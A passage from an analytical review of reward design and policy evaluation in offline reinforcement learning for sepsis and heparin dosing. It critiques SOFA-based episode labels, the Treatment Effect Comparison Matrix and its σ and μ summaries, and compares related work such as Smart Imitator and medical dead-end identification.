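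Other researchers treat unchanged scores separately. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* has a separate term for a score that stays the same above zero, because Raghu's group wanted to penalise high scores as well as rising ones. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) uses the same formula, subtracting 0.125 for each point SOFA rises, adding 0.125 for each point it falls, and subtracting 0.025 if it stays the same above zero. Another term covers changes in lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen.

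If we ignore lactate, the patient in the seven-step example earns 0.25 for two falls, loses 0.125 for one rise and loses 0.1 for four unchanged steps. The total of +0.025 is barely positive, which seems fair for a patient who hardly changed. A patient whose score stays at 15 for 20 steps loses 0.5, the same as for a four-point rise, while one whose score stays at 0 loses nothing. *medDreamer* (2025), a more recent system for sepsis treatment, also has a separate term for unchanged scores above zero.

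### Gaps in the records

Many unchanged scores reflect missing measurements rather than stable patients. A laboratory may measure platelets once a day, while the heparin study divides the day into six steps. Liu and colleagues filled the gaps by carrying the last value forward or by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between two measurements. The choice between these methods can change whether an episode counts as good.

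Suppose a patient's platelets are 124 one day and 100 the next, and nothing else changes. With interpolation, the count drops by 4 at each of six steps, so cxSOFA worsens every time and no step is good. If researchers carry the first value forward instead, the count stays at 124 for five steps and then drops to 100, so five of the six steps (83%) are good under cxSOFA. Under the original score, all six are good, because 124 and 100 fall in the same band.

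After filling gaps in the data, Liu and colleagues discarded any four-hour window that still lacked a heparin dose or a variable needed for SOFA. Discarding a window from the middle of a stay would make the states on either side consecutive, so a single step would cover at least eight hours.

Other papers handle missing data differently. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a system that plans sepsis treatment using simulated patients, calculates the change in SOFA between consecutive windows using only organ systems with data in both. This avoids inventing changes but misses real declines in unmeasured organs. *Compositionality in Time Series* instead gives an organ system with no data a score of 0. That would be risky for labelling steps, because a patient with a platelet count of 60 would seem to improve by two points when the laboratory stopped measuring it.

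### The size of a change

Although the continuous score, cxSOFA, measures changes more finely, the label counts good steps using only the direction of each change. A fall of 0.01 counts as much as a fall of three points.

The table compares four invented episodes, using the original score and a threshold of 0.7.

| SOFA scores | Patient survived | Good steps, text | Good steps, equation | First score minus last |
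|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 8, 7, 7 | yes | 29% (bad) | 86% (good) | +1 |
| 14, 6, 7, 8, 9 | yes | 25% (bad) | 25% (bad) | +5 |
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 12 | yes | 75% (good) | 75% (good) | −4 |
| 6 for nine steps, then death | no | 0% (bad) | 90% (good) | – |

The second patient's score fell by eight points in one step and then rose slightly in the next three, for a net improvement of five points. The episode counts as bad because the score rose in three of the four steps. The third patient improved slightly three times and then deteriorated by seven points, yet that episode counts as good.

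The last patient was stable for nine steps and died in the tenth. Liu and colleagues give the step before a death a reward of −15, but the count uses only its sign. The other nine steps have a reward of 0, so the episode is 90% good by the equation. At a threshold of 0.7, an episode that ends in death can be sorted as good if it has four or more steps and only the last is bad. Researchers could prevent this by putting every episode that ends in death in the bad group.

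Adding up the changes would preserve their size. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) does this for sepsis patients with two treatment stages. It measures benefit as the fall in SOFA at the first stage plus the fall at the second, and it tracks low blood pressure and high lactate separately as risks. By this measure, the second patient in the table did best and the third did worst among the survivors. But the sum depends only on the first and last scores, so a patient who went from 8 to 14 and back to 7 would have the same total as one who went straight from 8 to 7.

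### The threshold and the length of the episode

A higher threshold makes the good group smaller and more select. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being good, 88% of ten-step episodes are good at a threshold of 0.7, but only 38% are at 0.9 and 11% at 1. A threshold of 1 puts a patient who worsened once and then recovered in the same bad group as one who declined throughout.

The threshold also affects short and long episodes differently. At 0.7, a three-step episode counts as good only if it has no bad steps, while a four-step episode can have one. With the same 80% chance that each step is good, 51% of three-step episodes are good, compared with 82% of four-step episodes. Where researchers cut long records into segments can therefore change the labels.

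Small details of the definition matter for the same reason. In the paper's text, an episode is good if its share of good steps is above the threshold, but under the formal rule a share equal to the threshold is also enough. At a threshold of 0.7, a ten-step episode with seven good steps is good only under the formal rule. The notation also makes the divisor, $n$, the number of recorded states, including a final one with no treatment. An episode with two treatments has three states, so its share can't exceed 67%, and at a threshold of 0.7 it is bad even if the patient improved after both. In the earlier example with eight scores, dividing by eight instead of seven gives 25% and 75%, which doesn't change the labels.

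The 70% threshold between good and bad episodes has no medical basis. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could choose the good episodes instead, but note that expert evaluation is difficult when the experts disagree. In a small test, several clinicians could judge a sample of episodes without seeing the labels, to show which rule and threshold best match their judgements.

### What the stepwise split makes possible

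The stepwise split can produce two groups even when every patient survives, which sorting by survival cannot do. For example, it might divide 100 survivors into groups of 60 and 40, and researchers can then compare the policy with both groups.

SOFA scores can also distinguish between survivors. One survivor's score may fall steadily from 10 to 2, while another's fluctuates for a week and ends at 9. Sorting by survival treats their care as equally good, although the second patient spent much longer with failing organs and may leave hospital in far worse condition.

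Groups closer in size also make the comparison more precise. Sorting by survival would put only about 15 of the heparin study's roughly 800 validation patients in the bad group. If the policy's agreement with clinicians varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% margin of error for the difference in agreement between groups of 785 and 15 is about 13 points. With two groups of 400, it is about 3.5 points.

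However, this more precise gap now shows whether the policy resembles the treatment of patients whose scores mostly fell or held steady, which is less directly linked to survival. Under the equation's rule, some patients in the good group may even have died.

### Grading single decisions

Perera and colleagues also assume that clinicians' records mix good and bad treatment, but they grade individual decisions rather than label whole episodes. They use the grades to train a policy, whereas Liu and colleagues use their labels to evaluate one. Perera and colleagues' system, Smart Imitator, learned to dose fluids and vasopressors from 12,305 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, with a decision every four hours.

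Working with clinical experts, they wrote two rules for finding "nonoptimal" decisions. The basic rule requires three things to be true after the treatment:

- The SOFA score has risen.
- Lactate has risen and is at least 4 mmol/L.
- Mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80 mm Hg.

This rule is cautious because it leaves out any decision followed by only one or two of these signs. An unchanged SOFA score never makes a decision nonoptimal, which is similar to how Liu and colleagues' equation handles ties.

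Very ill patients often get worse even with the best available treatment, so the comparative rule judges each decision against those for patients in similar condition. A decision gets one point if SOFA rises, one if lactate rises and is above 2 mmol/L, and one if blood pressure falls and is below 65 mm Hg. The rule calls the decision nonoptimal if its points exceed the group's average. For example, a decision followed only by a rise in SOFA gets one point, which makes it nonoptimal in a group of mildly ill patients with an average of 0.4 but not in a group of very ill patients with an average of 1.5.

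Liu and colleagues' stepwise labels instead count a one-point rise as a bad step for any patient. But comparing patients with a group average will label some decisions nonoptimal even where all the care was good, because some decisions must be above average unless every decision in the group has the same number of points.

Perera and colleagues intend the comparative rule to penalise a treatment only when a clearly better one was available, but the formula compares what happened after one decision with what happened on average in the group, rather than comparing treatments. If two similar patients received the same dose and only one got worse, the rule could label the dose nonoptimal for one and acceptable for the other. Grading single decisions therefore doesn't fully remove the ambiguity that Perera and colleagues criticise in labels based on survival.

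The system then uses these grades to build a ranking. It learns one policy from the nonoptimal decisions and another, called optimal, from the rest, while also training the optimal policy to steer away from the nonoptimal decisions. It creates a middle grade, called "suboptimal", by choosing at random between the two policies' treatments, with equal probability, so no clinician's decision is labelled suboptimal. The system then learns a reward function that ranks the three grades in the right order, and it trains the final policy on those rewards.

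Perera and colleagues estimate a mortality of 11.9% for their policy with the comparative rule and 12.2% with the basic one, against 21.4% for clinicians. An earlier method, ACIL, which treats every decision in a surviving patient's episode as good, had an estimated mortality of 17.3%. The comparison with ACIL favours grading decisions separately, but ACIL differs in other ways too, such as relying on a model that predicts patients' future states. The estimates also rest on limited evidence, since the effective sample size for the comparative rule was only 860 out of 37,915 recorded decisions (2.3%).

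Comparing Smart Imitator's two sorting rules better isolates the effect of the rule, because the rest of the system stayed the same. Estimated mortality differed by 0.3 percentage points, so allowing for how ill patients were made little difference to the estimate.

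## What does comparing best and worst learned treatments with each group measure?

Liu and colleagues compare each group of episodes with the treatments the algorithm rates highest and with those it rates lowest. They arrange the four results in a Treatment Effect Comparison Matrix (TECM), modelled on the confusion matrix, a table that counts a classifier's right and wrong predictions.

| | Best learned policy | Worst learned policy |
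|---|---|---|
| Good episodes | OG (should be high) | WG (should be low) |
| Bad episodes | OB (should be low) | WB (should be high) |

The first letter stands for the policy, "optimal" or "worst", and the second for the group. If the algorithm has learned which doses help, clinicians' doses should resemble the optimal policy's in episodes that went well and the worst policy's in episodes that went badly.

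Including the bad episodes corrects a weakness of simpler comparisons. *medR* compares policies by their agreement with clinicians among survivors, which is equivalent to using OG alone. A policy that only copied clinicians would score very well on that measure. In the matrix, its OB would also be high, so the difference between OG and OB would be close to zero.

### The best and worst policies

Both policies come from the same Q-function:

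$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a) \qquad\qquad \pi'(s) = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose that in some state, heparin bands 0 (no heparin) to 4 (the highest dose) have Q-values of 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 3.5 and 2.0. The best policy $\pi^*$ then recommends band 2, and the worst policy $\pi'$ recommends band 4. Liu and colleagues include the worst policy, which nobody would use to treat a patient, because a Q-function ranks every treatment and evaluating only the top choice ignores the rest of the ranking. They argue that in critical care it also matters whether an algorithm can recognise poor treatments.

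### Measuring similarity

The researchers measure how close a recorded dose is to a policy's dose by counting the bands between them:

$$\mathrm{sim} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25\,|a_t - \pi(s_t)|}$$

| Bands apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With five bands, the similarity never falls below 0.5, even for a policy that always recommends the dose farthest from the clinicians'. A similarity of 0.7 lies between the scores for doses one and two bands apart, so the agreement is less close than it may sound.

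Policies that recommend medium doses have an advantage. No dose is more than two bands from band 2, so a policy that always recommends band 2 can't score below 0.67. If clinicians used all five bands equally often, this policy would average 0.79, compared with 0.71 for one that always withheld heparin.

Counting bands also distorts the differences between doses. Moving from no heparin to a trace of it counts as a difference of 0.2, the same as moving from 1.3 to 1.5 units/kg/hour, though only the first change determines whether the patient gets the drug. Doses of 4 and 20 units/kg/hour count as identical because the top band has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a band could confuse users, and they suggest learning continuous doses instead. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained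 policies that choose continuous doses of sedatives and painkillers. Researchers can compare the doses from such a policy with clinicians' doses in the units of the drug.

### From similarities to four numbers

The four numbers are not simple averages of similarity. For each good episode, the researchers first calculate $\rho_{og}$, the share of steps at which the clinicians' dose was at least as close to the best policy's dose as to the worst policy's. If this share is above the threshold $\tau$, the episode counts towards OG, and otherwise it counts towards WG. OG is then the average similarity to the best policy, multiplied by that share:

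$$\mathrm{OG} = \rho_{og} \times \frac{1}{|E_o|}\sum_{ep \in E_o} \frac{1}{|ep|}\sum_t \mathrm{sim}_o(ep,t)$$

Here $E_o$ is the set of good episodes that count towards OG, and $\mathrm{sim}_o$ is similarity to the best policy. WG is the average similarity to the worst policy in the remaining good episodes, multiplied by $1-\rho_{og}$. For each episode in the bad group, $\rho_{wb}$ is the share of steps at which the clinicians' dose was at least as close to the worst policy's dose as to the best policy's. Episodes with a share above $\tau$ count towards WB, and the rest count towards OB.

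An invented good episode with five steps shows the calculation:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' band | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best policy's band | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst policy's band | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Similarity to best | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Similarity to worst | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The clinicians were closer to the best policy at four of the five steps, a share of 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the episode counts towards OG. Its average similarity to the best policy is 0.89, and multiplying that by the share of 0.8 gives 0.71. The clinicians gave exactly the worst policy's dose at the last step, but that step adds nothing to WG.

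Each episode counts towards only one number in its row, so OG describes only the good episodes that already resemble the best policy. Suppose that 10 of 100 good episodes are in this set, with an average similarity of 0.95 and a share of 0.9. The other 90 have an average similarity of 0.7 to the worst policy, and the clinicians were closer to the worst policy at 60% of their steps. If each share describes only its own set of episodes, OG is 0.86 and WG is 0.42. These figures look excellent, even though the clinicians' doses were usually nearer to the worst policy's in 90 of the 100 good episodes. The number of episodes behind each figure would reveal such a case, but the published table doesn't include it.

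Because of the threshold, doubtful cases count against the policy. For example, a good episode that is closer to the best policy at 60% of its steps counts towards WG, and a bad episode that is closer to the worst policy at 60% of its steps counts towards OB.

The comparison counts ties in the policy's favour. Suppose the best policy always recommends band 1, the worst always recommends band 3, and clinicians give every patient band 2. This dose is one band from each, so every step counts as close to the best policy in good episodes and as close to the worst policy in bad ones. OG and WB are both 0.8, and no episodes are left for WG and OB. If the researchers enter zero for these, the policy seems to separate good from bad treatment almost perfectly, even though all patients received the same treatment. Leaving ties out, or counting half of them for each policy, would prevent this.

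### Gaps, confidence and bias

Liu and colleagues summarise the matrix with two gaps. The O-gap, OG − OB, is large if the best policy resembles good episodes more than bad ones. The W-gap, WB − WG, is large if the worst policy resembles bad episodes more than good ones.

To combine the four numbers, they define a "comprehensive confidence":

$$\sigma = \frac{2\cdot\mathrm{OG}\cdot\mathrm{WB}}{\mathrm{OG}+\mathrm{WB}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{OG}+\mathrm{WG}}{2\cdot\mathrm{OG}\cdot\mathrm{WG}}$$

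A higher σ is supposed to mean a better policy. The first fraction is the harmonic mean of the two numbers that should be high. It resembles the F1 score, which combines two measures of a classifier's accuracy. One would expect the second fraction to penalise the two numbers that should be low, OB and WG. As printed, however, it contains OG and WG, and the whole expression simplifies to

$$\sigma = \frac{\mathrm{WB}\,(\mathrm{OG}+\mathrm{WG})}{\mathrm{WG}\,(\mathrm{OG}+\mathrm{WB})} = \frac{1/\mathrm{WG} + 1/\mathrm{OG}}{1/\mathrm{WB} + 1/\mathrm{OG}}$$

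OB has dropped out, so σ stays the same however closely the best policy resembles treatment in the bad episodes. The second form shows that σ is above 1 exactly when WB is larger than WG. When WB is smaller than WG, raising OG lowers σ. For example, with WG at 0.4 and WB at 0.3, raising OG from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers σ from 0.84 to 0.82, even though the best policy now more closely resembles treatment in the good episodes.

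The other summary is a "comprehensive bias":

$$\mu = (\mathrm{OG}-\mathrm{WG}) - (\mathrm{WB}-\mathrm{OB})$$

Liu and colleagues call a policy aggressive if μ is positive and conservative if it is negative. μ compares how well the two policies separate in the good episodes with how well they separate in the bad ones, and it is zero if they separate equally well in both. The labels therefore don't describe the size of the dose, and a policy that always withheld heparin could count as aggressive.

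### Choosing between policies

The researchers choose between two policies by three rules:

1. If one policy has an O-gap and a W-gap at least as large as the other's, it is better.
2. If each policy has one larger gap, the policy with the higher σ is better.
3. Instead of using σ in this second case, researchers may use μ and choose the more conservative or the more aggressive policy, as the clinical situation requires.

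The formal statement of the third rule compares σ again where it should compare μ. A researcher who followed the rule as printed to choose a conservative policy would pick the one with the lower σ, which may not have the lower μ.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the need for σ with two invented policies. The first has an OG of 80%, WG of 30%, OB of 40% and WB of 70%. The second has an OG of 60%, WG of 50%, OB of 20% and WB of 40%. They write that the first policy has a lower WB, but in their figures its WB is higher. Both policies have an O-gap of 40 points, while the W-gap is 40 points for the first and −10 for the second, so the first rule is already enough to choose the first policy.

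Because the first rule uses OB and σ doesn't, the rules can go round in a circle. The following three invented policies show how:

| Policy | OG | OB | WG | WB | O-gap | W-gap | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.82 |

A beats B because both its gaps are larger. In the other two pairs, each policy has one larger gap, and B beats C and C beats A on σ. No policy is best, and a researcher who compares them in pairs will make a choice that depends on the order of the comparisons.

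The same rules determine when training stops. An algorithm such as CQL passes through the training data many times, and each pass, or epoch, produces a slightly different policy. Liu and colleagues stop training after η epochs without a new best policy, with η set to 50. For the four algorithms in their main table, the chosen epochs are 100, 150, 150 and 200. Stopping rules like this are common in machine learning, but they usually track a single number, and comparing policies by a single number can't produce a circle.

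### Recomputing the published table

The table shows the matrix for the four algorithms trained with the smoothed SOFA score, at a threshold of 0.7. The first four rows are Liu and colleagues' figures, rounded to three decimals. The gaps and recomputed values are calculated from their unrounded figures.

| | DQN | Double DQN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OG | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.689 | 0.788 |
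| OB | 0.395 | 0.346 | 0.368 | 0.326 |
| WG | 0.384 | 0.199 | 0.153 | 0.091 |
| WB | 0.485 | 0.362 | 0.513 | 0.312 |
| O-gap | 0.113 | 0.177 | 0.321 | 0.462 |
| W-gap | 0.101 | 0.163 | 0.360 | 0.221 |
| σ, published | 1.40 | 1.48 | 2.36 | 2.73 |
| σ, recomputed | 1.13 | 1.48 | 2.35 | 2.73 |
| σ, with OB in place of OG in the second fraction | 1.27 | 1.69 | 2.73 | 3.13 |
| μ, published | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
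| μ, recomputed | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The published σ and μ are right for three of the four algorithms, apart from rounding. For DQN, σ should be 1.13 instead of 1.40, and μ should be 0.036 instead of 0.113, though DQN ranks last with either set of values. Changing only one of DQN's four basic figures would not reproduce both published values, so the column must contain more than one error.

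Liu and colleagues choose CQL. It beats DQN and double DQN on both gaps but beats BCQ on only one. CQL's best policy separates good episodes from bad ones more clearly than BCQ's does, but its worst policy does so less clearly. The second rule therefore applies, and CQL wins on σ. It also wins if OB replaces OG in the second fraction of σ, so the apparent error in the formula doesn't change the choice.

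CQL's advantage on σ comes mainly from its very low WG, because σ divides by WG. If CQL's WG were 0.108 instead of 0.091, with everything else the same, the two algorithms would have the same σ. The plain sum of the two gaps is nearly the same for both, at 0.683 for CQL and 0.682 for BCQ. The published table has no intervals for these figures. It includes a statement that all the results passed a t-test at the 5% level, but not what the test compared.

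Other studies also give conflicting results for CQL and BCQ. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* compared them on fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. The difference in mortality between recorded treatments with low Q-values and those with high ones was 23 to 25 percentage points for CQL and only 13 to 15 for BCQ. Weighted importance sampling gave values of 31 to 51 for the versions of BCQ and 14 to 35 for those of CQL, though with standard errors of about 20. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement* (2024), a separate study of heparin in MIMIC-III patients, found that BCQ had the best results by weighted importance sampling.

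CQL's results are weakest for the bad episodes, where clinicians' treatment was no closer to its worst choices (WB 0.312) than to its best ones (OB 0.326). The W-gap is still positive because it compares WB with WG, and clinicians' treatment in good episodes resembled the worst policy even less. By contrast, BCQ's WB is well above its OB (0.513 against 0.368).

Liu and colleagues describe CQL's performance as "stable and balanced", but its μ of 0.71 is the highest of the four and indicates the least balance. The two policies separate by 0.696 in good episodes and by −0.013 in bad ones. The formula for μ subtracts the second figure, so CQL's failure to separate the policies in bad episodes slightly raises its score. Calling such a policy aggressive presents a weakness of the algorithm as a style of treatment.

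Two of CQL's figures are also too low for the printed formulas if each episode has its own share. At a threshold of 0.7, an episode that counts towards WG must have a share of at least 0.3, and similarity is at least 0.5, so WG can't be below 0.15, but CQL's is 0.091. By the same reasoning, WB must be above 0.35, but CQL's is 0.312. All the published figures are possible if the share is an average over the whole good or bad group. This may be what the researchers calculated, but the formulas don't make it clear.

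The ranking by σ matches the ranking by mortality among patients whose treatment matched each policy, with CQL having the lowest mortality. This is weaker confirmation than an independent measure would give, because the two methods calculate different proportions from much the same data. For example, if a policy matches 60 of 80 good episodes and 5 of 20 bad ones, it agrees with 75% of the good episodes and 25% of the bad ones. From the same counts, 60 of the 65 matching episodes, or 92%, went well. Average hospital stay doesn't follow the ranking by σ, since it was shortest for DQN, which had the lowest σ.

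### The patients behind the table

The published matrix comes from the validation episodes. The researchers also used validation episodes to decide when to stop training CQL. If they chose one of several epochs because its matrix looked good, that matrix will tend to look better than it would on new patients. Liu and colleagues write that CQL also did best in the test data, which would be a fairer comparison.

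It is also unclear who the patients were. The paper's text reports 3,879 abdominal and 516 other surgical patients from MIMIC-IV, and 133 abdominal and 1,368 other surgical patients from eICU. The table of patient characteristics has a heading that refers to abdominal surgery, but it implies about 1,865 patients from eICU, more than the 1,501 eICU patients in the whole study. The table also lists 222 eICU patients with chronic lung disease as 59.6%, but the rest of the column implies about 12%.

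Liu and colleagues also describe the treatment differently in different parts of the paper. They state in the abstract that the training patients received unfractionated heparin, but in the discussion they describe test data that include patients who did not receive heparin after sepsis began.

The most important discrepancy is still between the 1.83% mortality in the results and the 90-day figures of 22.5% and 14.7% in the same table. Another study of MIMIC-IV, *Early prophylactic anticoagulation with heparin alleviates mortality in critically ill patients*, allows a rough comparison. Of 3,211 sepsis patients who received preventive heparin injections soon after admission to intensive care, 14.7% died in hospital. These patients were not all surgical and received heparin differently, but their mortality was eight times the 1.83% figure.

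The death rate affects how much the researchers needed the stepwise split. At the combined 90-day rate of about 16%, about 130 of the roughly 800 validation patients would have died. The researchers could then also have calculated the matrix with episodes sorted by survival and checked whether both versions favoured the same algorithm.

### Worst or merely rare?

Because CQL penalizes rare treatments, the dose with the lowest Q-value may be one that clinicians hardly ever gave rather than a harmful one. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) points out that rarity alone does not make a treatment unsafe. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) notes that severe penalties on unfamiliar treatments can make policies too conservative.

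The strength of the penalty also affects agreement with clinicians. In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, making CQL's penalty ten times as strong raised the share of treatments that matched clinicians' from 10% to 26%. CQL fits this pattern in the heparin table, where it has the highest OG and the lowest WG and WB of the four algorithms.

When clinicians rarely give the worst policy's dose, small differences between WG and WB have a larger effect on σ. With an OG of 0.8, σ is 1.15 when WG is 0.4 and WB is 0.5, but 1.80 when WG is 0.1 and WB is 0.2, although the W-gap is 0.1 in both cases. If clinicians gave the dose equally often in good and bad episodes, WG and WB would be equal and σ would be 1, however rare the dose. Researchers could check for this effect by reporting how often clinicians gave the worst policy's dose, or limit it by choosing the worst treatment only from those that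 clinicians gave reasonably often.

In other states, the best and worst treatments may be almost equally good. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) looks for sets of near-equivalent treatments in sepsis records, so that clinicians can choose among them. The matrix can't show this because it uses only the order of the Q-values. If the five heparin bands have values of 4.60, 4.59, 4.58, 4.57 and 4.56, the first is "best" and the last is "worst", just as they would be with values of 10 and −10. A small change in the training data could swap them. If heparin has little effect on organ failure in most patients, many states may have such small differences between treatments.

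Even a well-founded worst policy doesn't directly affect what would happen to patients. Two algorithms might both recommend band 2 in every state, while one ranks band 0 last and the other band 4. Patients would receive the same treatment under both, but the W-gap and σ could differ. Comparison with the worst policy therefore tests the Q-function. It can help researchers decide whether to trust an algorithm's ranking of treatments, but it doesn't measure how well the recommended treatments would work.

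### Medical dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used reinforcement learning to find treatments to avoid, rather than the best treatment. These are treatments likely to lead to a medical dead-end, which the paper defines as a state from which the patient will die whatever clinicians do.

It uses two Q-functions, both without discounting. The first, $Q_D$, comes from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and the second, $Q_R$, comes from a reward of +1 for survival and 0 for everything else. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact,

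$$Q_D(s,a) = -\left(p_{\text{dead-end}} + p_{\text{now}} + p_{\text{later}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{dead-end}}$ is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the patient dies at once, and $p_{\text{later}}$ is the probability of a later death despite the best possible care. The sum in brackets is therefore the lowest risk of death still achievable after the treatment. From this they derive a limit on how often any policy should choose it:

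$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leaves an 80% risk of death even with the best care afterwards, $Q_D$ is −0.8 and a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

This measure has an absolute scale, unlike the lowest Q-value in the heparin work. Suppose the lowest achievable risk of death after each of the five heparin doses is between 1% and 2%. One dose still counts as the worst treatment in the matrix, but the dead-end method flags none of them. For a dying patient, the method may flag all five.

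Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to fluids and vasopressors in 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They flagged a treatment if $Q_D$ was at or below −0.25 and $Q_R$ was at or below 0.75. Among patients who died, the method flagged more than 12% of treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The treatments clinicians gave around the time of the first flag had clearly lower values than the safest five of the 25 options. The researchers conclude that better treatments were available.

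That conclusion depends on the estimated values, which come from the same records as the flags. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were probably extrapolating to treatments with little data. They had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments. They argue that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different because their SOFA scores and estimated values were similar before the first flag, but patients with similar scores can still differ in ways the records don't show.

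The method also needs deaths to learn from, because its rewards come only at the end of each patient's record. With no deaths, $Q_D$ would be zero for every treatment. Even in the MIMIC-III data, where almost 10% of patients died, the researchers had to add the final steps of patients who died to every training batch.

A later version of the dead-end method shows how much the penalty on rare treatments can matter. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) estimated the whole range of possible outcomes after each treatment, judged treatments by the average of the worst of these outcomes, and added CQL's penalty. They tested how well the flags distinguished patients who died from survivors among 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original method scored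 0.66 and the new one 0.79. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77.

The penalty considerably improved the prediction of death, so low values under CQL can contain useful information about risk. But a method can predict death well by identifying very ill patients, even if it can't identify which treatments harm them. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments.

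## Does a good episode mean good treatment?

Researchers who sort episodes into good and bad infer that the treatment was good if the patient improved. They then infer that a policy that agrees with such treatment would help future patients, but either inference can be wrong.

### The case for the labels

Liu and colleagues argue that their labels, which are based on changes in the SOFA score, are more objective than experts' opinions. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same records gets the same label, so experts don't need to agree. The rule can also label every step of thousands of hospital stays, which no panel of doctors could review, and it counts progress during the stay as well as survival at the end.

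Doctors reason similarly at the bedside when they give a treatment and watch whether the patient gets better. Liu and colleagues also intend only to choose between policies before clinical trials, and they call for prospective evaluations at many hospitals.

These are good reasons to prefer the labels to an informal opinion, but a rule that gives everyone the same answer can still be wrong.

### Patients who would have recovered anyway

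Many patients with sepsis recover, and some decline, whatever dose of heparin they receive. Their episodes count as good or bad all the same.

Comparing good episodes with bad ones gives some protection against this. Suppose 70% of patients improve regardless of the dose, and doctors choose doses for reasons unrelated to the patients' prospects. Any policy would then agree with the doctors' treatment equally often in good and bad episodes, apart from chance. Natural recovery alone therefore makes the labels noisy without favouring a particular policy.

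How noisy they are depends on how much treatment affects the score. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, studied this for fluids and vasopressors, using hourly records of 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. They trained 81 models to predict how much SOFA and two other measures of severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models used both the patient's condition and the doses given during those hours, and others used only one. If doctors' choices varied and made a difference, including the doses should have improved the predictions.

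The models' errors were nearly the same whether they received the real doses, zeros, or doses shuffled between patients. For SOFA, the differences were within 0.1 standard deviations. Separate models that tried to predict doctors' doses from the patient's condition did poorly, especially for fluids. Park and colleagues suggest that doses did vary, but too little to change outcomes measurably. They also acknowledge that their models may have used the doses badly, or that filling in missing values may have made patients look more alike than they were.

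This test could easily miss a worthwhile treatment effect, so their result doesn't show that treatment is useless. If a random half of patients received a drug that lowered SOFA by half a point on average, and changes in the score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, knowing who received the drug would reduce the prediction error by only about 0.5%.

Such a drug would also have little effect on the labels. If 50% of untreated patients improved, about 58% of treated patients would. A policy of always giving the drug would match the treatment given in 54% of good episodes and 46% of bad ones, a gap of 8 points.

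### Sicker patients get more treatment

A treatment that has no effect can produce a much larger gap if doctors give more of it to sicker patients. In the invented example below, 80% of mildly ill patients and 40% of severely ill patients improve, whatever their dose.

| Patients | Dose | Number | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | low | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Mildly ill | high | 10 | 8 | 2 |
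| Severely ill | low | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Severely ill | high | 40 | 16 | 24 |

Of the 60 patients who improved, 36 received the low dose (60%). Of the 40 who did not, 14 received it (35%). A policy that always recommends the low dose therefore has a 25-point gap, although the dose makes no difference. The gaps in the 2024 heparin study were 16 to 21 points when the researchers compared treatments directly.

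If the records don't separate mild from severe illness, a learning algorithm would choose the low dose too, because patients who received it improved more often. The same confounding would then produce both the policy and its good result.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* found this bias in policies learned from 21,189 intensive care stays. When patients in septic shock and healthier patients were grouped into the same state, those who received less treatment did better, so the algorithm recommended less treatment for everyone in that state. The researchers reduced the problem by regrouping patients using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. Patients within a state then received more similar doses of vasopressors, but some states still contained both groups.

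Even with the improved grouping, a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid had about the same estimated value as clinicians' actual practice. That is hard to believe for a group that includes patients in septic shock. The paper also points out that clinicians who know more than the records show may get better outcomes than a learned policy, even if the policy has the higher estimated value.

This objection applies less to Liu and colleagues' labels than to sorting by survival, which puts most of the sickest patients in the bad group. The labels depend on changes in the score rather than its level, so a very sick patient who steadily improves still counts as a good case.

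However, severity also affects how scores change. A patient with a score of 1 can improve by only one point, while a patient with a score of 15 has more room to improve but may also be more likely to get worse. Severity can therefore bias the labels in either direction. Comparing good and bad episodes only among patients who started in similar condition would reduce this bias, if the records capture what made them similar.

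### Treatments that count towards the score

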